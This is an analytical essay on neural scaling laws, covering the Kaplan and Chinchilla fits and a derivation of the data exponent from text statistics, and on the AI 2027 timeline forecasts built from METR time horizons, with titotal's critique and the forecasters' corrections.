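Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws for language models widely known in 2020. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, quotes their exponents as 0.095 for data and 0.076 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). With an exponent of 0.095, ten times as much data lowers the loss by about 20 per cent.

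Kaplan's formulas had no floor for the loss, and leaving it out can change an exponent drastically. Suppose the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.1 when the data grow a hundredfold. Without a floor, the exponent is 0.077, and another hundredfold increase should lower the loss to 1.47. With a floor of 2.0, the exponent is 0.5, and the same increase should lower the loss only to 2.01. Both curves fit both points exactly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found a similar effect in real losses from six published Pythia models. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the fit much worse.

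Kaplan's group also estimated how to divide a larger computing budget between network size and data. In their formula, the best network size grows as the budget raised to the power 0.73, so a budget ten times as large calls for a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5, which means increasing both network size and data 3.2-fold. Barkeshli and colleagues came close to both results with one set of small networks. They got roughly equal growth when they counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and a size exponent of 0.74 when they left these out. Much of the disagreement came from an auxiliary assumption about which parameters to count.

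Hoffmann's group also fitted a formula for size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They published exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, with a floor of 1.69. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a figure in the paper and could not reproduce the fit. They also pointed out that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann's group had probably made fewer than 500. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the recovered points and got exponents of 0.347 and 0.367 and a floor of 1.82.

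The published and refitted formulas nearly agree about Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann's group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They give it losses of 1.94 and 1.97, respectively, but 1.75 and 1.85 for a model with a hundred times as many parameters and tokens. The data exponent also varied when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted it separately for each network size, with most values between 0.3 and 0.6. The separate fits were more accurate, but they had many more free parameters and so more room for overfitting.

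OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and reported that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI says it made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or the computing power it used.

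### How far the curves extend

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted excess over the floor is off by about 5 per cent after a tenfold extrapolation and 15 per cent after a thousandfold one. The error band in the paper's example is conditional, like that of Shaposhnikov and Wetterich's Higgs mass. It assumes that the floor is known and that the losses follow a power law, and it leaves out the chance that new data or a new training method will change the curve.

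Several recent forecasts have been very accurate. Marin, an open project that develops language models, registered one of them in advance. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the notes to one of its models, the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of a network with 25 billion parameters, using 1/300 of the computing power of the training run. That is precise even for losses, which change so slowly that a small percentage error can be less impressive than it sounds. By the refitted Hoffmann formula, a 300-fold increase in computing power would take the loss from about 2.42 to 2.04, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by 19 per cent.

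The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to networks that process particle physics data, then trained five more networks with up to 113 times the computing power of the largest run in the fit. The worst prediction missed by 0.66 per cent. In *InfoLaw* (2026), a formula for language models was off by 0.15 per cent on average, and never by more than 0.96 per cent, on network sizes and mixtures of training text not used in the fit.

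Some predictions are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a formula that also covers repeated training on the same text. Fitted to networks with 14 and 30 million parameters, it predicted the losses of networks 2 to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the data used in the fit. On the scale of the Hoffmann formula, an error of 8 per cent would be over 40 per cent of the improvement from using 300 times the computing power, though the paper describes the fit as transferring cleanly.

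Part of the difference may come from how carefully people train the small networks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged those from small models unreliable. But its own experiments suggest that scaling laws hold even for networks of a few million parameters if researchers tune the training settings rigorously. A badly trained small network has too high a loss, which makes the curve look too steep. A forecast based on that curve may then fail because of the small runs, not the formula. People also have less reason to publish forecasts that missed, so Marin's registered forecast is better evidence than a similar result reported only after the fact.

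### From losses to test scores

Most people care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Suppose a small model answers a question with four options and gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.40. A larger model gives the right answer 0.30 and the same wrong one 0.35. The loss on the right answer falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but both models score zero if they pick the option with the highest probability. A model slightly larger than the second might get the question right. Scores can therefore stay flat and then rise suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

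In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance varies with loss. They found that, after the usual mathematical transformation, the relationship closely followed a straight line in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

Better results often come with restrictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error below 3 percentage points when predicting the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the training budget of those in the fit. The fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because such scores are noisy. This is sensible, but it means the formula wasn't tested on predicting when a model will start to do better than chance, and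 someone who wants to know when a new ability will appear needs that prediction.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests how well such fits predict the performance of a model that used much more computing power than the models in the fit. The target was how often a model with 12 billion parameters would solve problems within a given number of attempts. The predictions were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. The target model already existed, so the predictions were made in retrospect.

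Forecasters can also use a neural network instead of a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one on the past scores of many published models to predict how a new model's scores will continue. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. This helps anyone who only wants to predict the next score, which is the aim that suits the Akaike criterion. But the method does not start from a theory of why scores rise, so its success is not evidence for one.

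### Deriving an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) set out to calculate the data exponent without fitting it to losses at different amounts of data. Their theory covers networks large enough that only the amount of training text limits their performance. It combines two facts about language with an argument about noise.

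The first fact is that a longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Let Hₙ be the loss of a perfect model that sees the n tokens before the one it predicts. (H no longer stands for a hypothesis.) Cagnetta and colleagues assume that

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

where H∞ is the uncertainty that remains however long the context is. A larger γ means that uncertainty falls faster as the context grows.

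The second fact is that tokens influence which other tokens appear nearby. "Pepper" turns up shortly after "salt" more often than its overall frequency would suggest, but the effect fades with distance. They measure the strongest such correlation between tokens n places apart and assume that

correlation ∝ n^(−β)

The argument about noise is the same as in an opinion poll. In a text of D tokens, some pairs occur together by chance, and these coincidences produce false correlations of a size proportional to 1/√D. A real correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, so a network trained on D tokens can learn from tokens up to a distance n* at which

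(n*)^(−β) ∝ 1/√D, and therefore n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its loss is then close to that of a perfect model with n* tokens of context. Putting n* into the formula for Hₙ gives

L − H∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

so the exponent is γ/(2β).

They measured both quantities in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

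- TinyStories: γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185 ± 0.013
- WikiText: γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, so the exponent is 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141 ± 0.025

For TinyStories, ten times as much text should let a network use correlations 3.7 times as far back, which should reduce its excess loss by about 35 per cent.

### The comparison with trained networks

To test the exponents, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on different amounts of text, took the lowest loss for each amount, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales. They repeated the fit several times, starting with the points for the smallest amounts of text and adding larger ones each time. The predicted ranges below extend one standard error on either side, and the measured ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

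| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 10 points | 0.163 to 0.181 | |
| Measured, all 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

On TinyStories, the middle of the measured range lies within the predicted range when up to 10 of the 12 points are included. With 11 or 12 points, it falls below the predicted range, although the two ranges still overlap. On WikiText, the middle of the measured range lies within the predicted range with all 8 points included.

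We can compare the predictions with a rival hypothesis that every exponent from 0 to 0.5 is equally likely. The Bayes factor in favor of the TinyStories prediction is about 15 with the first 5 points and about 4 with all 12, and for WikiText it is about 7. This is respectable support for a theory that did not use the measured slopes, but a more specific rival would do better than this one. With all the points included, the measured exponents are about 0.162 for TinyStories and 0.154 for WikiText, so a guess that every ordinary text gives about 0.16 would have matched both. The two exponents do differ in the predicted direction when each fit uses 8 points, so the evidence that the exponent depends on the text is sensitive to how many points the fit includes.

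The TinyStories exponent also falls with every point added, from 0.186 to 0.162. A floor in the loss, H∞, could explain this. The theory predicts the slope of L − H∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted L without subtracting H∞, and L flattens as it nears H∞. They also measured γ without subtracting the floor, so the two omissions partly cancel. The omissions cancel fully only if both slopes cover the same range of context lengths, but γ comes from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, whereas the largest training sets let the networks use a few tens of tokens.

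A second test compares whole curves. The theory implies that the loss curves for different context lengths n should coincide when the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. For the GPT-2-style networks, the curves line up, and the match gets visibly worse when β is set outside its measured range. This test is harder to pass by luck than a test of a single slope, because one pair of numbers has to line up many curves.

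### Whether anything was left to choose

Cagnetta and colleagues describe the theory as having no free parameters. They never adjust γ or β to match the slope of loss against data, so the slope is use-novel in Worrall's sense. But measuring γ and β required several decisions, some better justified than others.

The researchers could not find γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length. Instead, they took the network trained on the most text and measured how its loss fell as the context grew. The theory's input therefore comes from the same kind of network that tests it. The circularity is limited, because γ describes how one network's loss changes with context length, while the test compares networks trained on different amounts of text. Other network designs gave compatible values of γ, which independently supports treating it as a property of the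 text. The paper is not fully consistent about γ for TinyStories, since one calculation uses 0.34 instead of 0.325, which raises the predicted exponent to 0.19.

Cagnetta and colleagues also used judgment in choosing the ranges for the fits. For TinyStories, they measured correlations up to a distance of 200 tokens because most of the stories end by then, a reason unrelated to the exponent they wanted. For WikiText, they used only the first three context lengths to find γ, because the losses had clearly settled only at those lengths. Three points are too few for a useful error estimate, so they estimated the error from four.

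WikiText's correlations follow a broken power law, falling at one rate over short distances and at another over longer ones. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance rate, up to 32 tokens, and ignored a peak near 10 tokens as a detail that a coarse theory should leave out. They had an independent reason for using the short-distance rate, which was that the networks could not yet use correlations at much longer distances. This reason also yields the new prediction that the scaling exponent should change once there is enough text for the usable distance to pass the break. Their reason for ignoring the peak is weaker, because the theory doesn't specify which irregularities are details.

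The clearest misfit is in networks styled after LLaMA, another family of language models. Their TinyStories curves line up best with a β of about 0.65, nearly four standard errors below the measured 0.88. If β is a property of the text, it should not change with the network. A β of 0.65 would also raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, but the measured slope still agrees with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the limited range of the data or to the architecture, and leave the question to later work. Either explanation is ad hoc for now, because no separate evidence supports it.

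The assumption of fast learning within the context has better support. Without it, the theory gives only

exponent = the smaller of δ and γ/(2β)

where δ describes how quickly a network learns to use the tokens already within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ separately for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found it larger than γ/(2β) each time. They made this check on one type of network and one collection of text. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, and they suggest that undiscovered architectures might achieve larger exponents than the formula gives. A defender could therefore excuse a miss in either direction by saying that the network belongs to another class, much as a physicist could call a pivot "still" only when the period comes out right.

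A fair test would first specify which class of networks the theory covers. Researchers could choose a standard transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and LLaMA), publish γ, β and the ranges for a new collection of text, and confirm that δ is large enough. If the measured exponent then fell well outside the predicted range, the theory would be wrong for the networks it was meant to describe. Computer code or artificial text would be better than more stories, provided the predicted exponent was far from 0.16. The present tests also cover only a few sentences of usable context, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

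### Other explanations for the same curves

Some theories concern the size of the network instead of the amount of text. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explores a model in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains the prediction for strong superposition, the case with the most overlap. If the features point in random directions, their squared overlap averages 1/m, where m is the width of the network, and the loss should be proportional to 1/m. The predicted exponent is therefore exactly 1, and the exponent measured in published language models was 0.91 ± 0.04.

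The match is close, although the difference is more than twice the stated error, and the review cautions that the match does not identify the mechanism. Under weak superposition the exponent depends on how often each feature occurs, so a defender needs evidence of strong overlap that is independent of the exponent. Converting width to a parameter count requires another assumption. If depth grows with width, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³ and the exponent for size is about 1/3, near the 0.35 of the refitted Hoffmann formula. At a fixed depth it would be about 1/2. None of this conflicts with Cagnetta's theory, which applies where size is no longer a limit.

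Dębowski does address the amount of text. He starts from Zipf's law, by which the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. From this he derives how fast new words appear as a text grows, then how much new information the text keeps supplying, and finally how slowly the loss must fall. Each step has its own assumptions, and the result is a limit on the exponent instead of a value. In Cagnetta's notation, the data exponent is at most γ if uncertainty falls with context at the same rate throughout a collection as within one story.

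That limit would be 0.325 for TinyStories, well above Cagnetta's 0.185. A network with an exponent of 0.25 would contradict Cagnetta's formula but not Dębowski's limit, and one with 0.40 would contradict both. Dębowski's theory is less likely to be refuted because it rules out fewer results. His derivation also doesn't use the decay of correlations, so changing β alone should change Cagnetta's exponent but not Dębowski's limit.

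It may still conflict with the data. Dębowski cites estimates from large text collections that correspond to a γ of about 0.2. Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 is below that limit, but the refitted Hoffmann exponent of 0.367 is above it. A fitted floor that is too high could again be responsible, because it makes the exponent too large. Dębowski himself doubts that any derivation can fully explain the variety of exponents found in experiments.

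Barkeshli and colleagues challenge the idea that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links. Each step depends only on the current point, and correlations between steps decay exponentially. The losses still followed power laws. They then trained models on text of increasing complexity, starting with artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it.

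| Training data | Data exponent | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the last | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Natural language | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for Cagnetta's mechanism, since one appears even where a longer context is useless. The second row of the table is a bigger problem for the mechanism. In that text, uncertainty stops falling after one token of context, so more training data cannot help a network by letting it use a longer context. Cagnetta's formula would then make the exponent depend only on δ, and there is no reason for δ to be near the value for natural language. But Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data exponent hardly changed.

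The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Barkeshli and colleagues kept the size of the network fixed for each fit, trained on the text once, and subtracted a floor from the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues enlarged their networks until size stopped mattering, went through the text many times, and subtracted nothing. These differences may be why one group finds a data exponent of about 0.5 for natural language and the other finds 0.15 to 0.19. Training Cagnetta's networks on text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and fitting all the losses in the same way, would show whether the exponent depends on long-range structure.

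## Forecasting dates from composite models of AI progress

A scaling law predicts the loss of a network that nobody has trained yet, but not when anyone will train it or what work it will be able to do. Forecasters who want a date usually plot some measure of what AI systems can do against time and extend the trend. Since 2025 many of them have used a measure from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems.

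METR gives the same tasks, mostly in programming and machine-learning research, to AI systems and to people with relevant expertise, and times the people. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this relationship for each system. A system's *time horizon* at a given success rate is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the curve passes that rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent.

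### From a horizon to a date

METR reported in 2025 that the horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is

wait = T₀ × log₂(H* / H₀)

where T₀ is the doubling time, H₀ the present horizon and H* the horizon that the forecaster is waiting for.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. METR's table of January 2026 gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for models since 2019. The wait is therefore 338 days or 745 days, so the month-long horizon arrives in January 2027 or in February 2028. The two rates come from the same table and differ only in the period fitted. (This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the 12-hour figure includes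 a correction that METR made after it had published the rates.)

The rate for the whole period seems fairly stable. METR (2026) changed its collection of tasks that January and again got 196 days. A chart by Poleg gives later fits of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Using 129 days would make the wait 490 days. In its original paper, METR suggested that growth might have sped up because companies had begun training models to do long tasks on their own, but warned that this could be a one-time boost. The forecaster has to decide whether the faster growth will last, and her decision can move the date by more than a year.

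The threshold H* is even harder to justify. Someone forecasting when AI will replace programmers has to judge which horizon would be enough, and she can't measure that before it happens. If her threshold is ten times too low, her forecast is too early by 3.3 doublings, which is 10 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. She is also extending the trend well past the tasks it was based on, since most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026).

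A *composite model* combines several separately estimated or guessed parts into one output. A well-known early example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her estimates of the computing power came from biology, and ranged from roughly the computation a human brain performs while growing up to the computation all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The two differ by about 17 orders of magnitude, so her date depended heavily on how she weighted them and the estimates between them. Her median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to around 2040.

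### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement gave forecasts of when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

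In the simpler of their two methods, the forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success and extended it to a threshold, which Lifland set at 10 years of work and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. They then added some months for the system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the wait to account for AI's expected help with AI research. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen, to produce a spread of dates.

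They also had to choose the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They described this curve in words, and the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal gave the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Let each doubling take a fraction α less time than the last. (α no longer means a scaling exponent.) The first n doublings then take

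t = T₀ × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving this for n, and using the fact that n doublings multiply the horizon by 2ⁿ, gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The power is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. The forecasters' central value for T₀ was 4.5 months and their α was 0.1, so this happens after 45 months, whatever the value of H₀. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, which is past that point, the result was a complex number.

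The next table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. Both start at 15 minutes and leave out any help from AI research.

| Months after the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the curves differ by about a fifth, too little to detect reliably by measuring a few models. After three years, one curve gives less than two weeks of full-time work and the other about five years. Researchers can therefore use new data to distinguish the curves only after much of the forecast period has passed.

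The threshold also matters much less on the accelerating curve. Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. With steady doubling, the two thresholds are reached 28 months apart, but on the accelerating curve they are reached less than 8 months apart. The date depends mostly on T₀ and α. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months if α were 0.05, and after 30 months if α were 0.15.

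### What titotal objected to

Since α has such a large effect, titotal was surprised that the forecasters had fixed it at 10 per cent in every run without explaining the figure. When someone on Reddit changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the forecasters' formula, which fitted best with an α of 8.4 per cent and a first doubling of about 4.6 months. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", also speeds up but never becomes infinite. The two fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

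METR had only 11 data points at the time and itself chose not to fit anything more complicated than steady exponential growth. By titotal's count, the full version of the simpler method has nine parameters, and the second method adds about five. Counting parameters as Akaike did would be misleading here, because the forecasters guessed most of the values instead of fitting them to METR's data. The blogger Zvi makes this point in their defence in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. This answers the charge of overfitting, but it means that each guessed value is an auxiliary assumption untested against the data.

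The forecasters preferred their second method. It starts with a predicted date for AI systems to match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, then follows the horizon trend for a while, and finally adds guessed delays totaling about two years. The supplement showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal read the program and found that it used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of this curve.

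A graph in *AI 2027* caused a further dispute. It showed a curve that neither method had produced, on which each doubling was supposed to get 15 per cent easier, not 10 per cent. When OpenAI released new models, two of the scenario's authors posted the models' horizons next to this curve as weak evidence for the forecast. The forecasters have since explained that they chose the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story, so it was tuned to the date it appeared to predict. They also point out that their actual model predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the new results would have looked even better against it. That is a fair point, but high horizons in 2025 are evidence of fast doubling, which both shapes of curve allow.

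### The case for accelerating growth

Lifland and his colleagues rejected most of the critique in a reply late in 2025, and said that they should have given accelerating growth a probability above 45 per cent. They agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence for such growth, and relied on two conceptual arguments.

One argument starts from METR's definition of a task's length as the time people need to complete it. A system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system can be built with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

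The original supplement had doubts about this argument, because METR grades a system on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats people. A system that always did a little worse on longer tasks would have a finite horizon even if people did worse still. In the reply, Lifland imagines human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal. Suppose each attempt at a task has only a 2 per cent chance of success, but the programmers can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success when they get one. Their chance of succeeding at least once is

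1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

which is above the 80 per cent that the horizon requires. He concludes that an infinite horizon is likely for a superhuman system, though not certain. The condition that they can recognise success carries much of the weight, since checking a very long project may be nearly as hard as doing it.

His other argument is that later doublings should be easier because progress in the skills they require carries over from one long task to another. To go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, a system mostly needs more specialised knowledge, which differs by subject, whereas going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, which are similar in every long project. titotal doubts that this holds for language models, because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long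 ones.

These arguments give some support to the claim that growth will accelerate eventually, but they don't show that the acceleration had begun at 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. To test the second point, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. He found that the formula made growth too fast at short horizons relative to long ones. His own coding experience suggested that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He kept the formula because he found nothing better that was equally simple, but lowered his central α to 8 per cent. The value of α was an unsupported guess, but nothing suggests that the forecasters picked 10 per cent to get a date in 2027, so on this evidence it wasn't an ad hoc assumption.

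The reply also answers the objection about the 15 nanoseconds. Lifland says that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. Under the 10 per cent rule, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and the horizon would become infinite after some 160 years instead of 45 months. The curve also implies that doublings should have taken longer in the past, when horizons were shorter.

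### What the forecasters corrected

The original model matched the past poorly, according to titotal's calculation. It implied that AI research was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped it up by only 3 to 30 per cent.

Lifland traced this to a mistake in the program. He had set the speed-up from AI at 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder, and the program estimated the values in between. At the halfway point it used the geometric mean of the two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. He had meant it to average only the amounts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting the mistake made the median date nine months later. This correction, changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own changes together moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November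 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

The forecasters paid each critic $500. They also gave α a range of values, corrected and relabelled the graph, withdrew an argument about the delay between training and release, and added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They dropped the RE-Bench step from their next model, partly, they said, because they lacked time. They consider corrections of this size normal in a young field, and mention an earlier model of AI progress by Tom Davidson, in which fixing an error moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030. The comparison shows that they were not unusually careless, but suggests that the published spread of dates in such models leaves out a large source of error.

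With the mistake fixed, the accelerating curve matched the older data much better and the steady one worse. Lifland calls this largely luck, because nobody had compared the curves with those data before publication. If so, the data were use-novel, and the match gives the accelerating curve some support. But he found the mistake only after titotal had shown that the model fit them poorly, much as Chamseddine and Connes rechecked their approximation after the Higgs turned out lighter than they had predicted.

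The match is also loose. METR's estimates imply that GPT-3, from 2020, had an 80 per cent horizon of about 2 seconds. If we count back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes, the 10 per cent rule places the 2-second horizon 69 months earlier, and steady doubling every 4.5 months places it 40 months earlier. The actual gap was about 57 months, roughly midway between the two. The forecasters give this old measurement little weight because they doubt that a 2-second horizon means much for a model like GPT-3.

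### Moving thresholds and new anchors

At the end of 2025 the group released a new model with a new milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. He also cut the required horizon from 3 years to 1 year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

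On a steady trend with a doubling time of 4 months, cutting the threshold to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. That would be about a third of the total change, and less if the trend is accelerating. Lifland's median moved by about as much as that total, from early 2032 to mid-2030, with a new doubling time of 4.5 months and no reported change to his threshold. The faster trend therefore probably caused most of the change.

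METR's measurements can contradict the doubling time, but not the new threshold, which assumes that a one-year horizon is enough. If a system reached that horizon and companies kept their engineers, the forecast would have missed, but Kokotajlo could raise the threshold for the same kind of reason that he lowered it. That reason may be good, since he had learned something about what the systems can do, but he reported no test that favored one year over two.

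By August, AI Futures Project had made this objection itself, calling it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group added two other ways to estimate the date, one from the leading AI company's revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. It gave most weight to uplift.

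In the simple version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the value for the milestone. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the final uplift at 20, so the wait is

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, for which he had very different estimates. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less likely to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's own staff the average was 4.

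| Present uplift | Doublings to an uplift of 20 | Wait at 5 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggested about 2 months, which the forecasters raised to 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of its trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

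All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods could have disagreed, and Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they already had a date in mind. The forecasters admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the inputs had come from people who did not know the earlier dates.

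The August forecasts are also conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible. If the milestone came late after a government or company had slowed development, the delay would not contradict the forecasts.

### Guesses that look like measurements

The most general objection to such models predates *AI 2027*. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, the statistician Stark (2022) uses the term "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number to something and then concluding that the result must mean something because it is a number. His examples come from earthquake hazards, climate policy and other fields, but not AI.

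Stark objects that many modellers treat judgement as equivalent to measurement, as if thinking hard about an object's weight were the same as putting it on a scale. A scale has a measurable error. People's estimates tend to be biased and to stay too close to the first number they hear, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. If a modeller enters such estimates as probability distributions and runs a simulation, the output looks like an experimental result but is based only on opinion.

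This describes parts of the *AI 2027* model well. According to the supplement, going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so an α of 10 per cent is that impression written as a parameter. The program then used it to calculate dates. The starting horizon and the doubling time, however, came from METR's tests, and the model would be much worse without them.

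Lifland answers that people can't avoid relying on a forecast. For someone deciding whether to go to law school, whether paying for years of study is worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI could do a lawyer's job. If she refuses to estimate the date, she is still acting on a guess, usually that it is far away. He thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. In his first response to titotal, which Zvi quotes at length, he called the model the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where his dates came from, criticise them and build something better.

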